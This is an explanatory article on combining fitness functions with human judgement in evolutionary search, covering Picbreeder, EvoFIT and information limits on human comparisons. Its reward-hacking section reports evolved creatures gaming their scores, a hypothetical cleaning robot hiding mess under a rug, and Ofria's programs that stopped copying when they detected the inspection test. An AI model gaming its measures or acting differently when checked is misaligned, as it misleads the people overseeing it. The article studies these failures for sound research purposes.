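# Scalable oversight of evolved solutions: combining fitness functions with human judgement

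## Evolutionary search and the qualities a fitness function leaves out

Evolutionary search is a design method in which a computer keeps a population of candidates (designs, programs or behaviours), makes altered copies of them, and uses the best as parents for the next round. Researchers have evolved lenses, electronic circuits, robot gaits and furniture this way. The computer usually picks the best candidates using a formula. But people often want qualities that no formula captures, or that only a slow and expensive test would reveal, and then a person has to judge. *Scalable oversight*, a term from AI safety research, means getting reliable guidance from a few of these slow human judgements while using signals that are quick to compute for most of the search.

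### The evolutionary loop

For example, suppose a designer describes a chair by a dozen numbers, such as leg length, leg thickness, seat width and the angle of the backrest. The computer then works as follows.

1. It draws the numbers at random for 100 chairs, the first population.
2. It scores every chair. A simulator puts a 120-kilogram load on the seat and adds up the weight of the material. A chair that breaks scores zero; among those that hold, a lighter chair scores higher.
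3. It keeps the 20 chairs with the highest scores and discards the other 80.
4. It fills the 80 empty places with offspring. Each one copies its numbers from one or two of the survivors, with a few small random changes. Then the computer goes back to step 2.

After 100 generations, the search has scored about 8,000 different chairs. The rule in step 2 is the *fitness function*, a computed score that determines which candidates become parents. *Selection pressure* is how strongly the search favours high scorers when it picks parents. Keeping only the best 5 chairs in step 3, instead of 20, would raise it. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims (1994) ran the same loop on populations of several hundred simulated creatures built from blocks, and bred them for swimming, walking and jumping.

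Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, compare selection by a fitness function to a horse breeder mating the fastest animals. The comparison is limited because a fitness function scores only what it was written to measure, while a breeder who wants speed will still notice a limp or a vicious temper.

The final chair will be light and will hold the load, but it may be miserable to sit on. The score doesn't include comfort or looks. Padding and a shaped seat add weight, so a search that rewards lightness will tend to remove them, and will tend to do so more thoroughly with stronger selection pressure or a longer run.

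A fitness function that leaves out some qualities can still produce useful designs. In the 1990s Peter Bentley evolved tables using scores much like the chair's, which measured whether the top was flat, whether the table stood upright under a load, and whether it was light enough to carry. Professional designers had told him this was impossible, partly because they could not see how anyone would write a meaningful fitness function for a table. Lehman and colleagues report that the search produced several working designs, and that a physical table resulting from the project has been in use for nearly two decades. It presumably helped that people want little from a table beyond the qualities he scored.

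### What tends to stay out of the score

Taste is the most obvious quality that a fitness function leaves out. In *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, a survey of about 250 papers, Takagi (2001) divides design problems into those where success can be measured numerically and those, such as creating pictures and music, where it depends on a person's impression. He doubts that anyone can write such impressions as an explicit function.

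Sometimes only one person knows the right answer. Takagi's examples include fitting hearing aids, where only the wearer hears the result, and reconstructing a suspect's face, where the target is in a witness's memory. Experts have knowledge of this kind too. Marc Schoenauer and his collaborators evolved maps of underground rock from the echoes of controlled explosions, using a standard geological criterion as the fitness function. The maps scored very well, but they showed chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, and an expert said that nobody with even the slightest experience of seismic data could take them for a solution.

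The score leaves out harm to bystanders for a different reason, which is that no designer can list every possible harm. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that earns reward for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for knocking it over, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage the walls, and someone would have to think of those too. For the chair, the equivalents might be legs that gouge the floor or a gap that traps a child's fingers.

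Readability, meaning whether a person can understand a result well enough to repair or trust it, matters most for circuits and programs. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to tell a high-frequency signal from a lower one. After 5,000 generations it did so perfectly, but only at the temperature of his laboratory, and it depended on quirks of that particular chip. When he disabled elements that had no connection to the main circuit, performance got worse, apparently because of electromagnetic coupling between the parts. His score measured how well the circuit told the signals apart, so a circuit that no engineer could understand would score as well as a readable one that performed the same.

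Finally, designers often don't recognise a requirement until they see a solution that violates it. One evolutionary search produced an optical system that met the formal specification and beat two families of supposedly optimal designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. No one had thought to limit the thickness, and interviewing the designers beforehand probably wouldn't have revealed the need to. Lehman and colleagues see some value in such failures because they push people to state the problem more explicitly.

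### No formula, or a measurement that costs too much

*A Comprehensive Survey of Fitness Approximation in Evolutionary Computation* (Jin, 2005) distinguishes two obstacles that can keep a quality out of the fitness function. In art, music and some industrial design, there is no explicit model to compute, so a person has to do the evaluation. Aerodynamics has a good model, but a single three-dimensional simulation of airflow took more than ten hours on a high-performance computer of the time. If the chair had needed such a simulation, running 8,000 of them would have taken one machine about nine years.

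The chair has one quality of each kind. Comfort is closer to the kind that is slow to measure, because someone has to build the chair, have people sit in it for an hour, and ask them how comfortable it is or record how much they shift about. One sitter would need about four working years to test every chair. Looks can be measured only by asking people who have seen the chair for their opinions.

The difference matters when someone wants to know how wrong a quick substitute is. An engineer can check a simplified airflow model against the full simulation, and the full simulation against a wind tunnel. Faster computers also make the full simulation less of an obstacle. Looks can only be checked against a person's judgement, and faster computers don't help with that. Takagi admits that a person's preferences shift from one session to the next, though he cites simulations in which evolutionary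 search coped well with that much noise. Once a designer accepts careful human judgement as the standard, however, the two obstacles are similar in practice, because in both cases the search has an accurate source it can consult only rarely.

### Cheap proxies and occasional inspection

Amodei and colleagues describe this problem in machine learning using the example of an office-cleaning robot. The robot's true objective is roughly how happy the user would be after a few hours inspecting the result in detail. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so training has to rely on *proxies*, quick measures that stand in for the quality people care about, such as whether the user seems happy or whether any dirt is visible. They suggest combining a limited number of evaluations of the true objective with frequent evaluations of an imperfect proxy. In one version, the learning system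 chooses when to request an evaluation of the true objective.

Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, applied the problem to evolutionary search by supposing that someone evolves the cleaning robot's controller. The easiest fitness function to use is the amount of dirt the robot picks up, which it can record itself, but a robot that knocks over a plant to get at more dirt scores well. If a person glances at the room instead, a robot that hides the mess under a rug scores well. Testing by hand how dirty the carpet is before and after the robot runs is more accurate, but it takes far too much work to repeat for every candidate. Even this test would miss a smashed flowerpot beside a spotless carpet, so a full inspection has to cover the whole room.

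It is hard to predict how badly a proxy will mislead. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) gives an example in which a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the proxy counts one point for each clean room. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 respectively, the proxy correctly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning only the kitchen, since the true values are 2.5 and 2. If the kitchen is instead worth 3, the proxy still gives the same ranking, which is now wrong. Whether the proxy does harm therefore depends on the room values, which the designer left out to keep it simple.

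Amodei and colleagues hoped that rare but reliable inspections would discourage tricks like hiding a mess under the rug, because a learning system that relies on routine feedback to predict the final verdict has a reason to avoid making that feedback misleading. That argument doesn't transfer easily to evolution, because an evolved robot controller doesn't anticipate inspections and leaves fewer offspring only if its own score drops. If an inspector sees one robot in fifty, most of the robots that hide messes will still breed, unless the inspector's findings also change the routine score for the rest. A related difficulty, which Lehman points out, is that evolutionary methods assign one fitness value to a candidate's whole trial, while the proposal for machine learning assumes rewards at each moment. He suggests training a model to predict fitness from a record of what the robot sensed and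 did (preference models, which predict human judgements, come up later).

Later authors use the term "scalable oversight" more broadly. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey, applies it to two difficulties, the cost of frequent human evaluation and behaviour too complex for people to evaluate well. Evolved programs can present both difficulties, whereas a chair presents only the first. In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) expect the load on evaluators to grow during a run, because systems that keep generating novelty produce more complex results over time. They argue this in a position paper and do not measure it.

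### When the score goes up and the design does not improve

*Reward hacking* means raising a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure, and people who work with evolutionary search know it well. The best-known case is from Sims's work on virtual creatures. He wanted creatures that could travel over land and scored each one on its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. The search produced tall, rigid bodies that fell over, turning their height into speed. Some added a somersault to keep moving. Sims fixed the test by letting each creature settle before its movement began to count.

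Peter Krcah later bred creatures for jumping. He first scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, but some runs produced static towers. So he instead scored the height reached by the block that had started lowest. Some very tall creatures then appeared to jump nearly ten times better than before. When Krcah watched them, he saw a heavy head on a long thin pole. The creature kicked its foot off the ground and toppled head first, which swung the foot, the block being scored, high into the air.

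Charles Ofria's case bears more directly on inspection. He was evolving small self-copying programs and wanted to stop their copying rate from improving, so he measured each mutant's rate in a separate test and eliminated it if it copied faster than its parent. The rates in the main population eventually rose anyway, because the test always used the same inputs and programs had evolved that stopped copying when they met those inputs. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Programs evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that boosted their copying rate, so some of them passed the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment.

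These stories come from the collection by Lehman and colleagues, who chose 32 standout anecdotes from 90 submissions. The anecdotes show that reward hacking happens in many kinds of search, but not how often.

Patching often works. Sims evolved creatures that walked and swam, and Ofria found his fix. But both were working on a closed task that they could rerun as often as they liked, and they risked only their time. Each repair also depended on a person noticing that something was wrong, and Krcah's numbers alone looked like a great success. A repair covers only the exploit that someone has seen. William Punch evolved low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms with an energy model that physicists had vetted, and the search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists patched the model, the next run broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. Amodei and colleagues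 expect workable exploits to become more likely as systems grow more complex and have more strategies available. A robot evolving in a real office would also break the vase before anyone had added a penalty for breaking it.

There is surprisingly little research on oversight within evolutionary computation, given how familiar these problems are. Lehman's explanation is that researchers choose experiments that avoid them. They build sparse simulated worlds that contain only what the task needs, and they are unlikely to pursue or publish an experiment in which an easily computed score is unavailable or fails. A bad fitness function looks like the experimenter's own mistake, to be corrected before the reported experiment begins. This is an insider's impression, and Lehman doesn't count abandoned experiments, but it fits the history of the anecdotes, most of which had circulated only by word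 of mouth.

### Quality-diversity search

The loop described so far ends with one winner. *Quality-diversity search* returns an archive of good candidates that differ in chosen features. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced a simple and widely used version, MAP-Elites. The designer picks a few features, such as a chair's seat height and the angle of its back, and divides their ranges into a grid. Each cell holds the best-scoring chair of its type found so far. The computer picks a chair from the grid at random, alters it, scores it and measures its features. The new chair goes into the matching cell if the cell is empty or if it scores higher than the chair already there. At the end, a person can look over a range of light, strong chairs, from low stools to high-backed seats, and choose among them using criteria that nobody programmed. Within each cell, though,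 the fitness function alone still determines which chair is kept, so a comfortable chair that is slightly heavier than a competing one is discarded before anyone can try it.

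## Interactive evolution: a person selects the parents

A person can guide an evolutionary search toward qualities that no formula captures by judging the candidates. In *interactive evolution*, the computer makes the offspring as before, but a person looks at each generation and either chooses the parents or scores the candidates so that the computer can choose. A person can't be expected to look at 8,000 chairs, so interactive searches use small populations and few generations. According to Takagi's survey, a normal session for one person lasts 10 to 20 generations.

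The method goes back to *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), in which the biologist Richard Dawkins described Biomorphs, a program that illustrates evolution by letting the user breed simple drawn figures. In 1991 Karl Sims, who later evolved the virtual creatures, bred images from mathematical expressions in the same way. In his 1993 museum exhibit, visitors chose the parents by standing in front of the pictures they preferred. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) lists later programs that bred jazz solos, dancing figures and three-dimensional models.

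### A session step by step

Picbreeder, a website that Secretan and colleagues opened to the public in August 2007, is a good example of the procedure. A user who starts from scratch follows these steps.

1. The program shows 15 images, which at first are simple random patterns.
2. The user selects the ones they like, anywhere from 1 to 14 of them, without giving scores or reasons. If none appeals, they can ask for a fresh set or go back to an earlier generation.
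3. The program mates and mutates the selected images to make the next generation. A slider controls how large the changes are.
4. The user repeats steps 2 and 3 until they see an image they want to keep, and publishes it on the site.

The program has no stopping rule. A session ends when the user is satisfied or gives up.

Almost all of the about 10^1,444,944 possible colour images of 500 by 400 pixels look like static, so a person would have no basis for choosing among random ones. A small network of formulas, called a compositional pattern-producing network, therefore draws each picture, and mutations change the network instead of the pixels. For every point in the image, the network takes the horizontal position, the vertical position and the distance from the centre, passes these numbers through functions such as sine waves and bell curves, and outputs a colour. A bell curve has the same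 value on both sides of its peak, which gives symmetry, and a sine wave gives repetition. Mutations change the strength of a connection or add a new function or connection, so the images can become more intricate over the generations.

### Picking, rating, comparing and voting

Picking parents is easy for the user, but it records only that some images were better than the others on the screen, not how much better they were or whether this generation improves on the last. Ratings on a scale can in principle show both, and they allow comparisons between candidates that nobody has seen side by side. However, this requires people to use the scale the same way from one day to the next, and they often don't.

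A *pairwise comparison*, a judgement of which of two candidates is better, needs no rating scale. It suits sounds because a listener choosing among 15 melodies would have to remember the earlier ones while hearing the rest. But finding the best of 15 candidates takes 14 comparisons, while a Picbreeder user can often do it in one look.

Designers can also pool the choices of many people. The Living Image Project, which ran online from September 2006 to November 2007, showed a population of evolved images on a web page and let each visitor cast up to 25 votes a day. After 300 votes, the next generation replaced the current one. In 14 months the project collected 8,346 votes but got through only 25 generations, about as many as one enthusiast might manage alone in an evening or two. Secretan and colleagues add that the voters had no way to coordinate. If half of them want a face and half want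 a landscape, the parents they choose may lead to neither.

### Picbreeder: many users, no common goal

Picbreeder lets any user continue evolving an image that someone else has published, without a vote. Secretan and colleagues call this branching. The original stays on the site, so people with different tastes can take the same image in different directions.

By August 2010 the site had more than 7,500 published images, 827 of them made by the researchers. Users evolved a published image for about 20 generations on average in a single session (the median was 11). Counting earlier users' sessions, the average image had about 151 generations behind it, spread over nearly ten ancestral sessions, so branching clearly let evolution continue beyond the limits of one person's patience.

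It is less clear that the extra generations made the images better. The top-rated images had an average of 154 generations behind them, against 151 for the site as a whole, and the correlation between an image's total generations and its rating was only 0.088. Secretan and colleagues point out that 98% of the 763 top-rated images took more than 20 generations, the length of a long solo session, but a long ancestry doesn't distinguish these images from the rest.

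Better evidence that the users' choices mattered comes from a comparison with random selection. Secretan and colleagues bred images by choosing parents at random, using the same kind of network and a similar range of generations. These images had more structure than visual noise but didn't resemble anything, whereas Picbreeder users had produced recognisable faces, fish, insects and landscapes. The comparison is somewhat biased in the users' favour, because they published only the images they liked, and nobody removed the dull images from the random set.

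Most top-rated images had parents that were not top-rated. Some of those parents may have had too few votes to qualify, since the category required at least three and the average image had fewer than two. Still, a site that deleted every image outside the category would have lost the ancestors of many of its top-rated images.

These images reflect the taste of rather few people. Ten users, about 2% of those registered, published over half of the top-rated images, and one user published more than 2,500 images in total. Most visitors only looked at the images. Stanley's *The Picbreeder Experiment* reports almost 10,000 images and over 1,000 users after seven years, so growth had slowed after the first three. Secretan and colleagues concede that neither Picbreeder nor interactive evolution in general can match skilled artists.

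### EvoFIT: a face that only the witness can recognise

On Picbreeder, an image succeeds if somebody likes it, but a witness to a crime has one particular face in mind, and nobody else can tell whether the search is getting closer to it. With traditional police software, the witness describes the face and then picks out eyes, a nose and a mouth from a catalogue. People are poor at this, partly because they recognise faces as wholes and quickly forget the details needed to describe them.

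EvoFIT, developed by the psychologist Charlie Frowd and his collaborators, lets the witness breed the face instead. Its statistical model, built from photographs, reduces a face to a list of numbers, each of which alters the whole face, perhaps making it longer or older. According to Frowd (2021), in *Forensic Facial Composites*, the witness sees an array of 18 faces, selects those that most resemble the offender, and gets a new array made by combining the numbers of the selected faces. A rival system, EFIT-V, shows nine faces, and Frowd doubts that the exact number matters. *Do intoxicated witnesses produce poor facial composite images?* describes an experiment in which witnesses went through only two complete rounds of selection, then adjusted features such as skin tone and the fullness of the face, and added hair at the end.

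Laboratory researchers know whose face the picture should show, so they can measure how well this works. In the standard test, a volunteer looks at an unfamiliar face for about a minute, returns a day or two later, and constructs the face with a trained interviewer. Other volunteers, who do know the person, then try to name the picture. After a two-day delay, people correctly named 1.3% of the composites made with a catalogue system called PRO-fit and none of those made with another, E-FIT, compared with 8.1% of a police artist's sketches.

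Early versions of EvoFIT were not much better, and one from 2007 had a naming rate of only 11%. Frowd's group then noticed that witnesses got the hair roughly right but the inner features wrong, although people who know a face rely mostly on its inner features to recognise it. When the group blurred the hair and ears during selection and added sliders for qualities such as age and weight, the naming rate rose to 24.5%. When they hid the hair and ears completely until near the end, it rose to 45.6%. The highest rate for EvoFIT, 73.8%, came from a study that also had witnesses judge the person's character before starting, and showed the finished picture from the side, which makes errors in the face less obvious.

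In *A Decade of Evolving Composite Techniques*, Frowd, Erickson and colleagues (2015) pooled 23 studies with 6,464 naming attempts and concluded that EvoFIT composites were over four times more identifiable than those from catalogue systems or sketch artists. That figure is an odds ratio from a logistic regression. If people can name 10% of one system's composites, four times the odds means about 31%, not 40%. More importantly, only one of the 23 studies tested EvoFIT directly against a catalogue system. The other comparisons are between experiments that used different target faces, although the regression adjusts for the delay, the interview and the type of target. The analysis also leaves out EvoFIT's early prototypes, and its lead author is EvoFIT's developer.

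Lewis (2023), in *Fixing the Stimulus-as-a-Fixed-Effect Fallacy in Forensically Valid Face-Composite Research*, argues that many of these studies also make a statistical error by treating their ten or so composites as if they were the only ones of interest. Some composites are easier to name than others because some witnesses are better at the task, so a system can look good because its ten happened to be easy to name. Lewis simulated 10,000 experiments comparing two equally good systems. The usual analysis reported a significant difference in 20% of them, when the rate should have been 5%. The pooled analysis probably has a similar problem, since its thousands of naming attempts concern only 432 composites, which would make its results look more precise than they are. Luck is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 1% against 25% that has been found repeatedly, but the benefits of the smaller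 refinements to the procedure are more doubtful.

It is also unclear how much of EvoFIT's success comes from evolution. EFIT-V breeds faces too, and in one study people named 20.3% of its composites after a short delay, no better than catalogue systems under similar conditions. Frowd reports that a catalogue system reached 87.1% in a study where witnesses first judged the person's character and then built the inner features before the rest. So a good part of the improvement seems to come from directing the witness's attention to the right part of the face. Evolution helps because the witness only has to recognise a likeness. UK police rules forbid using catalogue systems with witnesses who struggle to recall all the features of a face, but those witnesses can still use EvoFIT.

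In early police trials, EvoFIT composites led to an arrest in 23.4% of cases. Frowd and Hancock (2010) note that this is close to the laboratory naming rate of 24.5%, and take it as a sign that the system works in both settings. But a name in the laboratory counts only if it is correct, whereas the police can arrest the wrong person. The arrest rate also doesn't show how many arrests a sketch would have led to. In a later trial with an improved version, 60% of composites led to an arrest and about one in seven to a conviction.

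The evidence so far is fairly reassuring that looking at dozens of wrong faces does not corrupt the witness's memory, which is the only standard the search has. *Advances in Facial Composite Technology* found that systems of this type led to no more mistaken identifications than the older catalogue systems. An earlier meta-analysis cited by Frowd and Erickson's group found that constructing a composite made people better at identifying the target afterwards.

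Fitting a hearing aid by ear has the same structure, but the result is harder to check. A clinic can test how many words the wearer understands, but it has no test like the naming test for whether a voice sounds natural to them.

### What happens when the image becomes a target

Picbreeder's users had no shared goal. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested what would happen if a search had one. They took six images that users had evolved and ran Picbreeder's own software with a fitness function that rewarded resemblance to one of them. The software had produced these images before, so a failure couldn't mean that it was unable to produce them.

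The fitness function compared each candidate with the target on the brightness of each pixel and the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels. For a feature with value c in the candidate and t in the target, it computed a difference of 1 − e^(−5|c − t|), which is zero for a perfect match and approaches 1 as the values move apart. It averaged these differences into an error E, and the fitness was 1 − E². A run succeeded if the fitness rose above 0.75, a threshold that Woolley and Stanley checked by looking at the resulting images. Each run had a population of 150, ten times what a Picbreeder user sees, and ran for up to 30,000 generations.

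| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs (of 20) | Average generations when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | – |

Even the successful runs produced inefficient networks. The original crescent's network had 7 connections, while those of the re-evolved crescents averaged 26. Woolley and Stanley think this happens because the fitness function rewards any small patch that improves the match, so the search keeps adding pieces and never finds the simple overall structure.

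They attribute the failures to the fact that an image's ancestors often look nothing like it. The skull descends from images that resembled a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. A search that rewards resemblance to a skull will discard the doughnut, but users kept it because they liked it, without needing to foresee the skull.

Woolley and Stanley checked that their fitness function could guide a search, which partly answers the objection that it was crude. When they supplied the correct network layout for the simple pattern and left only five connection strengths to evolve, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. They also argue that a more accurate measure of resemblance would do worse, because it would penalise the doughnut more heavily. That is plausible for measures that compare the finished pictures, but they didn't test any others. For example, a measure that rewarded symmetry might have kept some of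 the useful ancestors.

The experiment suggests that people keep promising intermediate forms when they are free to choose whatever interests them. It doesn't show that people are better than a fitness function at reaching a given target. Nobody asked the Picbreeder users to produce a skull, and they produced it once, among thousands of other images. Woolley and Stanley say that even a person would find it virtually impossible to evolve the skull again from scratch, and that people who come to Picbreeder wanting a particular image often get frustrated. A person with a checklist for the finished image would probably discard the same ancestors that the fitness function did.

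Search can also keep odd intermediate forms without a person selecting them. *Novelty search* is an automated method that selects candidates for behaving differently from earlier ones. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley found that it solved some deceptive mazes more often than a search that rewarded getting close to the exit. A computer can detect success in a maze by checking whether the exit has been reached, but on Picbreeder a person still has to notice that an image looks like a skull.

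EvoFIT is an apparent exception, since the witness has a fixed target and selects by resemblance. The difference is probably in the starting point. Every array in EvoFIT already consists of plausible faces, so a face that looks more like the offender is a sensible parent for one that looks even more like him. Picbreeder starts from simple patterns, and a pattern's resemblance to a skull is a poor guide to whether it will eventually lead to one. Choosing by resemblance seems to work when the designer has already built most of the structure into the candidates.

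### Inside the networks

The inefficient crescents raised the question of whether the way a search reaches an image affects the network that draws it. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) looked inside the networks behind several Picbreeder images, including a skull, a butterfly and an apple. For comparison, they trained other networks to draw the same images, using stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method in machine learning. This method repeatedly adjusts a network's connection strengths to reduce its error.

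Both kinds of network drew the same image, but their units did so differently. In the Picbreeder networks, single units often corresponded to a coherent feature of the picture. Units in the trained networks drew disorganised patchworks, and changing one connection altered the picture incoherently. Kumar and colleagues call the first organisation unified and factored, and the second fractured and entangled. They also checked whether the contrast held under other analyses. When they recombined the skull network's units into the patterns that explained most of the variation, the trained network looked slightly less fractured but still far less orderly than the original. The difference was also clear when they changed many connections of the butterfly networks at once in random directions.

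This matters to anyone repairing or building on an evolved design, because a coherent part is easier to change without breaking the rest. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) examines a related advantage in the same kind of matched networks. According to its title, the well-organised networks were more resistant to catastrophic forgetting, in which learning something new makes a network lose what it learned earlier. The study starts from the 2025 contrast, so it extends that finding but doesn't independently check it.

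Human selection may not fully explain why the Picbreeder networks were tidier than the trained ones. The Picbreeder networks also had no fixed target, started small and grew piece by piece, and changed by mutation, while the trained networks had a target from the outset and changed by gradient descent. Any of these differences could matter. In their experiment, Woolley and Stanley kept the growth and the mutations but replaced the users with a target, and the networks still came out bloated. This suggests that the target is part of the cause, although they measured the size of the networks and not how well organised they were. To separate the effect of human taste from the effect of having no target, someone would have to run the same software with an automated, goal-free rule such as novelty search and compare the networks.

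## What a human judgement costs and how much it tells the search

An interactive search that shows a person 30 candidates in each of 50 generations requires 1,500 judgements. At 10 seconds each, they take about 4.2 hours of undivided attention. Judging the 8,000 chairs from the automated search at the same rate would take about 22 hours. Both searches are small by the standards of evolutionary computation, but most people would give up well before finishing either.

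### How long people keep judging

Takagi's limit of 10 to 20 generations per person is a rule of thumb, but it fits the length of sessions on Picbreeder. The size of each generation depends on how many candidates fit on the screen or, for sounds and films, how many a person can remember. SBART, a program for breeding pictures, shows 20 at a time, so 10 to 20 generations contain 200 to 400 pictures. At 10 seconds each, judging them takes about 33 to 67 minutes.

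Some tasks need much less human judgement. In one experiment in Takagi's survey, children selected the Lego robots that moved in the most interesting way, and a population of only nine robots produced good results after five to seven generations. Takagi suggests that such searches can stop early because they have no exact target. Two results that the user can't tell apart are equally good for that user, so the search only has to reach the right region.

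Speeding up the search doesn't always make it less tiring for the people judging. Takagi and his colleagues developed a method that fits a curve to the scores to guess where the best candidate lies. It found good solutions sooner on seven mathematical test functions, but they found no significant reduction in fatigue in the only task they tested with people, which was drawing faces. That result is a reason to be careful with claims about fatigue that come from simulations.

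### The most that a choice can convey

A choice among n candidates has n possible outcomes, so it conveys at most log2(n) bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Choosing the best of 16 chairs conveys at most 4 bits, and 20 such choices convey at most 80. That would be just enough to set each of the chair's 12 numbers to one of 100 values, which takes 79.7 bits (12 × log2(100)).

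Eighty bits are a tiny fraction of the 4.8 million needed to specify a colour image of 500 by 400 pixels. The average published image on Picbreeder took 151 generations to evolve. In each generation, users can select any number of the 15 images on the screen, which conveys at most 15 bits, so their choices can account for fewer than 2,300 bits in total. The rest comes from random mutation and from the structure the designers built into the networks.

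People can convey more per screen if they give fuller replies. For a screen of 16 candidates, the upper limits are as follows.

| Reply | Possible replies | Bits at most |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the best one | 16 | 4 |
| Select some, but not all | 65,534 | 16 |
| Rate each on five levels | 153 billion | 37 |
| Rank all 16 | 21 trillion | 44 |

The fuller replies also take more effort, and few replies come near these limits. A reply carries the maximum information only if every possible reply was equally likely beforehand and the person makes no mistakes. If one chair on the screen is obviously the best, choosing it conveys very little. Late in a search, when all 16 chairs are near-identical siblings, the choice may be close to random and so convey almost nothing about what the person wants. It helps to choose questions whose answers are in real doubt, which preference models make easier.

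### Lower bounds for search by comparison

Teytaud and Gelly (2006), in *General lower bounds for evolutionary algorithms*, used this kind of counting to prove a theorem about every search that relies only on comparisons. Suppose a design consists of d numbers between 0 and 1, and the search must get each one within ε of its best value. After c comparisons there are only 2^c possible sequences of answers, so the search can end in at most 2^c different places. Random mutations don't get around this limit. Since the best design could be anywhere, the search needs about (1/ε)^d possible end points to be sure that one is close enough, so c must be at least about d × log2(1/ε).

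Each comparison can therefore, at best, multiply the guaranteed error by 2^(−1/d). For a chair described by 12 numbers, that factor is 0.944, so halving the error takes at least 12 comparisons with any algorithm. The limit applies even to very simple fitness functions, such as the distance to the best design. Teytaud and Gelly describe a simple method that comes close to this limit on an easy problem, so a general bound of this kind can't be much stricter. Teytaud and Fournier, in *Lower bounds for evolution strategies using VC-dimension*, improved the bounds and extended them to designs made of discrete choices.

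The theorem assumes that the search must find one particular point. If many designs would do, fewer comparisons are enough. If one in a million possible chairs would satisfy the sitter, the search needs about 20 bits, which five perfect choices among 16 would provide. This probably helps explain why sessions of 10 or 20 generations often succeed.

People sometimes choose wrongly, though. A comparison that is right with probability p conveys at most 1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log2(p) − (1 − p) log2(1 − p) is the *binary entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the errors are. The limit is 0.53 bits at p = 0.9, 0.19 at 0.75, and 0.03 at 0.6. Getting 80 bits from a rater who is right 75% of the time therefore takes at least 424 comparisons, or about 71 minutes at 10 seconds each. A rater who is right 60% of the time would need more than seven and a half hours.

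This calculation assumes the same p for every comparison, but two nearly identical chairs are harder to compare than a bar stool and an armchair. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, worked out how much that matters. They define error as how much worse the design found is than the best one. If comparisons stay equally reliable however similar the candidates are, the error can shrink exponentially with the number of comparisons, T. In a popular model of human comparisons, the person's impression of each candidate varies randomly, and they pick whichever seems better at that moment. Under that model, no method can guarantee an error that shrinks faster than √(d/T). At that rate, halving the error takes four times as many comparisons.

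Jamieson and colleagues assume that the answers are independent of one another, and that quality varies like a smooth bowl with a single best point. Real design problems are often more rugged, but this doesn't lower the bound, which also holds for any wider class of problems that includes the smooth ones. Because it is a worst-case result with unspecified constants, it shows how the number of comparisons grows but not how many a particular chair needs.

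They found that numerical scores containing random errors are subject to the same √(d/T) limit as comparisons, so in the long run, asking a person only "better or worse?" is nearly as informative as asking for such a score. The error shrinks much faster, in proportion to 1/T, when the search has access to even a noisy gradient, meaning the direction in which the design should change. A rater who asks for a lower seat is arguably supplying part of a gradient.

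Comparisons between nearly equal candidates take the most work. If the person's own impression is the standard, these comparisons also matter least, and the person can stop. They can matter when the person is inspecting for something else, such as safety, because two chairs may look almost the same even though a hairline crack makes one of them dangerous.

### Inconsistency, drift and order

The formulas assume that mistakes are independent, and some are. A designer can estimate how common these are by showing a rater some of the same pairs twice. A rater whose answers are independently right with probability 0.75 will give the same answer both times only 62.5% of the time (0.75² + 0.25²). But a consistent rater isn't necessarily a good one. Someone who always picks the chair on the left will repeat every answer unless the designer swaps the sides the second time.

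Other errors change as the session goes on. Takagi points out that people score candidates relative to the current generation, so a picture that earns four out of five early on might earn two after the user has seen better ones. This causes errors in any method that reuses the old scores. Rankings within a generation are safer, because a rater who becomes stricter toward all candidates still puts them in the same order. *Lower Bounds for Evolution Strategies* argues more generally that using ranks instead of exact scores makes these searches robust.

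Ranks don't help if the person's taste itself changes. Someone may start out wanting a plain chair and find after ten generations that they like curves. Neither preference is a mistake, and people often look at designs to find out what they want. But the search may have discarded most of the curved chairs in the early generations. An archive of old candidates lets the user go back to them.

The order in which candidates appear can also affect how people rate them. A decent chair may look excellent after five ugly ones. In an ordinary rating experiment, researchers can shuffle the order so that such effects tend to cancel out. An evolutionary search can shuffle only within a generation, because the generations themselves come in a fixed order. Mixing a few old candidates in with the new ones can help the designer notice both order effects and drift, but it requires some extra judgements.

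### Pooling several raters

Suppose three raters compare the same two chairs, and each is right with probability 0.75, independently of the others. The majority is right if all three are right (0.75³ ≈ 0.42) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.75² × 0.25 ≈ 0.42), so the probability that the majority is right is 0.84. With five raters, it rises to 0.90.

Pooling three raters' answers into a comparison that is right with probability 0.84 conveys about 0.37 bits, twice as much as a single rater's answer, but takes three times the work. Three raters who each judge a different pair can convey up to 0.57 bits in total. It is therefore usually better to spread the raters over more pairs during the search, when a later generation can make up for a badly chosen parent. Pooling makes more sense for the final choice, since no later generation will correct it.

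Pooling also helps less when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose they are judging photographs, and in one pair out of five the camera angle hides a crooked leg, so all three choose the wrong chair. On the other pairs, each is right about 94% of the time. Each rater's overall accuracy is still 0.75, but the majority now reaches only 0.79. Even a thousand raters couldn't get above 0.80, so a photograph from another angle would help more than another rater.

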